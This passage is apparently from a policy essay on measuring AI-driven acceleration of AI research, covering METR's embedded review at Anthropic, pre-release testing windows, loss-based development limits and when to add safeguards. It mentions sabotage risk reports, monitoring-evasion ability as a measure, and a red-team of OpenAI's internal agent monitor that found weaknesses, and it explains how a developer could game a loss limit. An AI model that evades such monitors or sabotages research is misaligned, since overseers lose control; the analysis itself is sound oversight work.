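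Records of internal use avoid that problem but require other assumptions. Kwa (2026) estimated researchers' speedup from the eightfold rise in merged code, assuming that the quality and verbosity of each line had not changed. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold rise represents less than three times as much work. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

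### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

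Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

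The uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models or method. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

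METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing used for training. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, but called this a highly uncertain guess. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has passed a factor of two could then depend on whether it counts the whole acceleration or only AI's share.

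Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and METR's Ajeya Cotra read the assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. It agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after that date, about as long as METR's time horizon takes to double.

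Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

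That reason is plausible, since a description of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to its competitors. For the same reason, the most important evidence will often be the hardest to publish. METR's conclusion may still be right, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment, which METR itself regretted.

### What an embedded evaluator can see

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access to its staff and records, as METR did at Anthropic. METR (2025) had already planned to assess each developer as a whole instead of one model at a time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving them employee-like access (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

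A benchmark shows how well a model does a set of tasks. An embedded evaluator can also find out when most employees got access to a model, how they use it and what they do differently as a result. Anthropic researchers gave METR two explanations for the speedup that no test of a model could reveal. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

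METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. This matters because AI can speed up research as soon as a company's own staff start using it. If Anthropic never released a powerful model, the public might never be able to test it, but it could still help build its successors.

Interviews and internal records don't replace tests, though. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. The often-quoted twelvefold speedup in employees' own work came from emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

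The company also controls what an embedded evaluator sees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the project it withdrew a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

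*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way to make redacted evidence useful. Governments would set up confidential reporting of measures such as how companies divide their computing power and how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions. They could then compare companies or publish industry totals without revealing one company's methods to another. The paper also recommends tracking several measures together. For example, greater use of AI in important decisions would be more worrying if people were also finding more defects in AI-written research.

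### Thirty days before release

Evaluators outside a company have much less time. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in *Lawfare*. A METR evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, so a comparable government test would leave at most two to three weeks to examine odd results.

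That would be enough time to use an existing test but not to replace a saturated one. The UK AI Security Institute took five months to build its Zero Energy cyber range, and the longest MirrorCode run lasted 19 days. If a model passed everything in the first two weeks, evaluators would have a little over two weeks to find harder tasks, check that they were fair and run them, so they need harder tasks ready before the model arrives.

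An investigation like METR's at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks, wouldn't fit in 30 days either. A government could instead keep evaluators inside companies continuously and use the 30 days only for questions about the new model. Keeping them there would also deal with a weakness in counting back from release, because a model can speed up AI research while only employees have it.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

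In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining-loss curve and proposed that developers adopt shared limits based on loss, which can be measured without building new tasks, and on other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Developers can measure loss early, and it captures improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing alone would miss. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra described loss as a natural measure for such limits, and that Altman called the publication OpenAI's most important in some time.

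Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a basis for a limit, partly because it does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, gives his other two objections, which are that developers can change the loss figure by choosing a different training setup or test format, and that a limit could push them toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

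*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of how to game a limit that forbids low loss. The example is a hypothetical, very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it would comply with any such limit.

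A developer could also use a less obvious version of this trick. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives each correct token. If a developer trained a model to give one correct token in every thousand a probability of e^(−100), those tokens alone would add 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 to the loss. That would hide more than half of OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4o to its unreleased November model, while barely affecting most of the model's work. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, but they would also have to judge harder cases, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a different training objective.

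Companies could also use the time under a limit on loss to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If OpenAI's loss would otherwise keep falling at its recent rate of 0.156 a year, then after a six-month limit the company might have methods good enough to lower its loss by another 0.078 in one step, about half the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone could also steal or leak those methods before the limit ends.

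Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because a delay gives people time to prepare even if progress later catches up, and because developers might lift the limit gradually or never. They would prefer a version that also restricted research into better methods. They also want an independent body to judge compliance, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one. They think reinforcement learning on today's base models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss alone could fail at its main purpose even if every company obeyed it.

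Kaplan's alternative is to use several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer might then game one measure and still exceed the limit on another. How well this works depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose there are three independent measures, each of which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones:

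| Development stops if | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure is over its limit | 99% | 27% |
| At least two are | 90% | 3% |
| All three are | 51% | 0.1% |

If a model were stopped only when all three measures exceeded their limits, a developer could avoid this by gaming just one, so adding measures would make the rule weaker. Under the strictest rule, the developer would have to game all three, but the rule would also stop more than a quarter of safe models. Combining real measures would help less than the table shows, because a more capable model tends to score higher on all of them.

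### Which mistake costs more

When tests can't show that a dangerous ability is absent, a developer can assume it is present and add safeguards, or wait for evidence that it is present. Suppose *U* is the cost of unnecessary safeguards and *M* is the cost of leaving a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth adding when the chance *p* that the ability is present satisfies

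*p* > *U*/(*U* + *M*)

If missing the danger would be nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Anthropic's survey could not help with either decision, because its lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%.

The right choice also depends on how burdensome the safeguard is. Writing a report on how a model might sabotage its developer's work is much less burdensome than withholding the model, so a small suspicion can justify the report without justifying withholding. Anthropic acted on this distinction with Opus 4.6. After Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report meeting the AI R&D-4 standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to judge subjectively whether each had crossed the threshold. It did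 not otherwise treat Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold.

Anthropic could have made either kind of mistake in 2026. METR later agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, so full ASL-4 protections would probably have been an unnecessary expense. If every false alarm delays a product, a company may lose business to less careful competitors and become less willing to act on the next alarm. Anthropic may have made the opposite mistake with the models of 15 July, because METR found in November that they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR still judged the risk low, so the late finding may have done no harm, but an early warning that comes four months late is much less useful when models are improving this fast.

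Waiting for clearer evidence makes the most sense when people would notice the danger early and could still limit the damage. A released model has many users who might report a problem, and its developer can restrict access. When a model speeds up research inside a company, outsiders may see nothing until the next model comes out. There is therefore more reason to assume the ability is present when a model is used internally, although pre-release testing mostly focuses on the public launch.

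A developer that assumes a model has the ability needs evidence about its safeguards rather than the model's limits. Evaluators can test the safeguards directly. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified the fixes.
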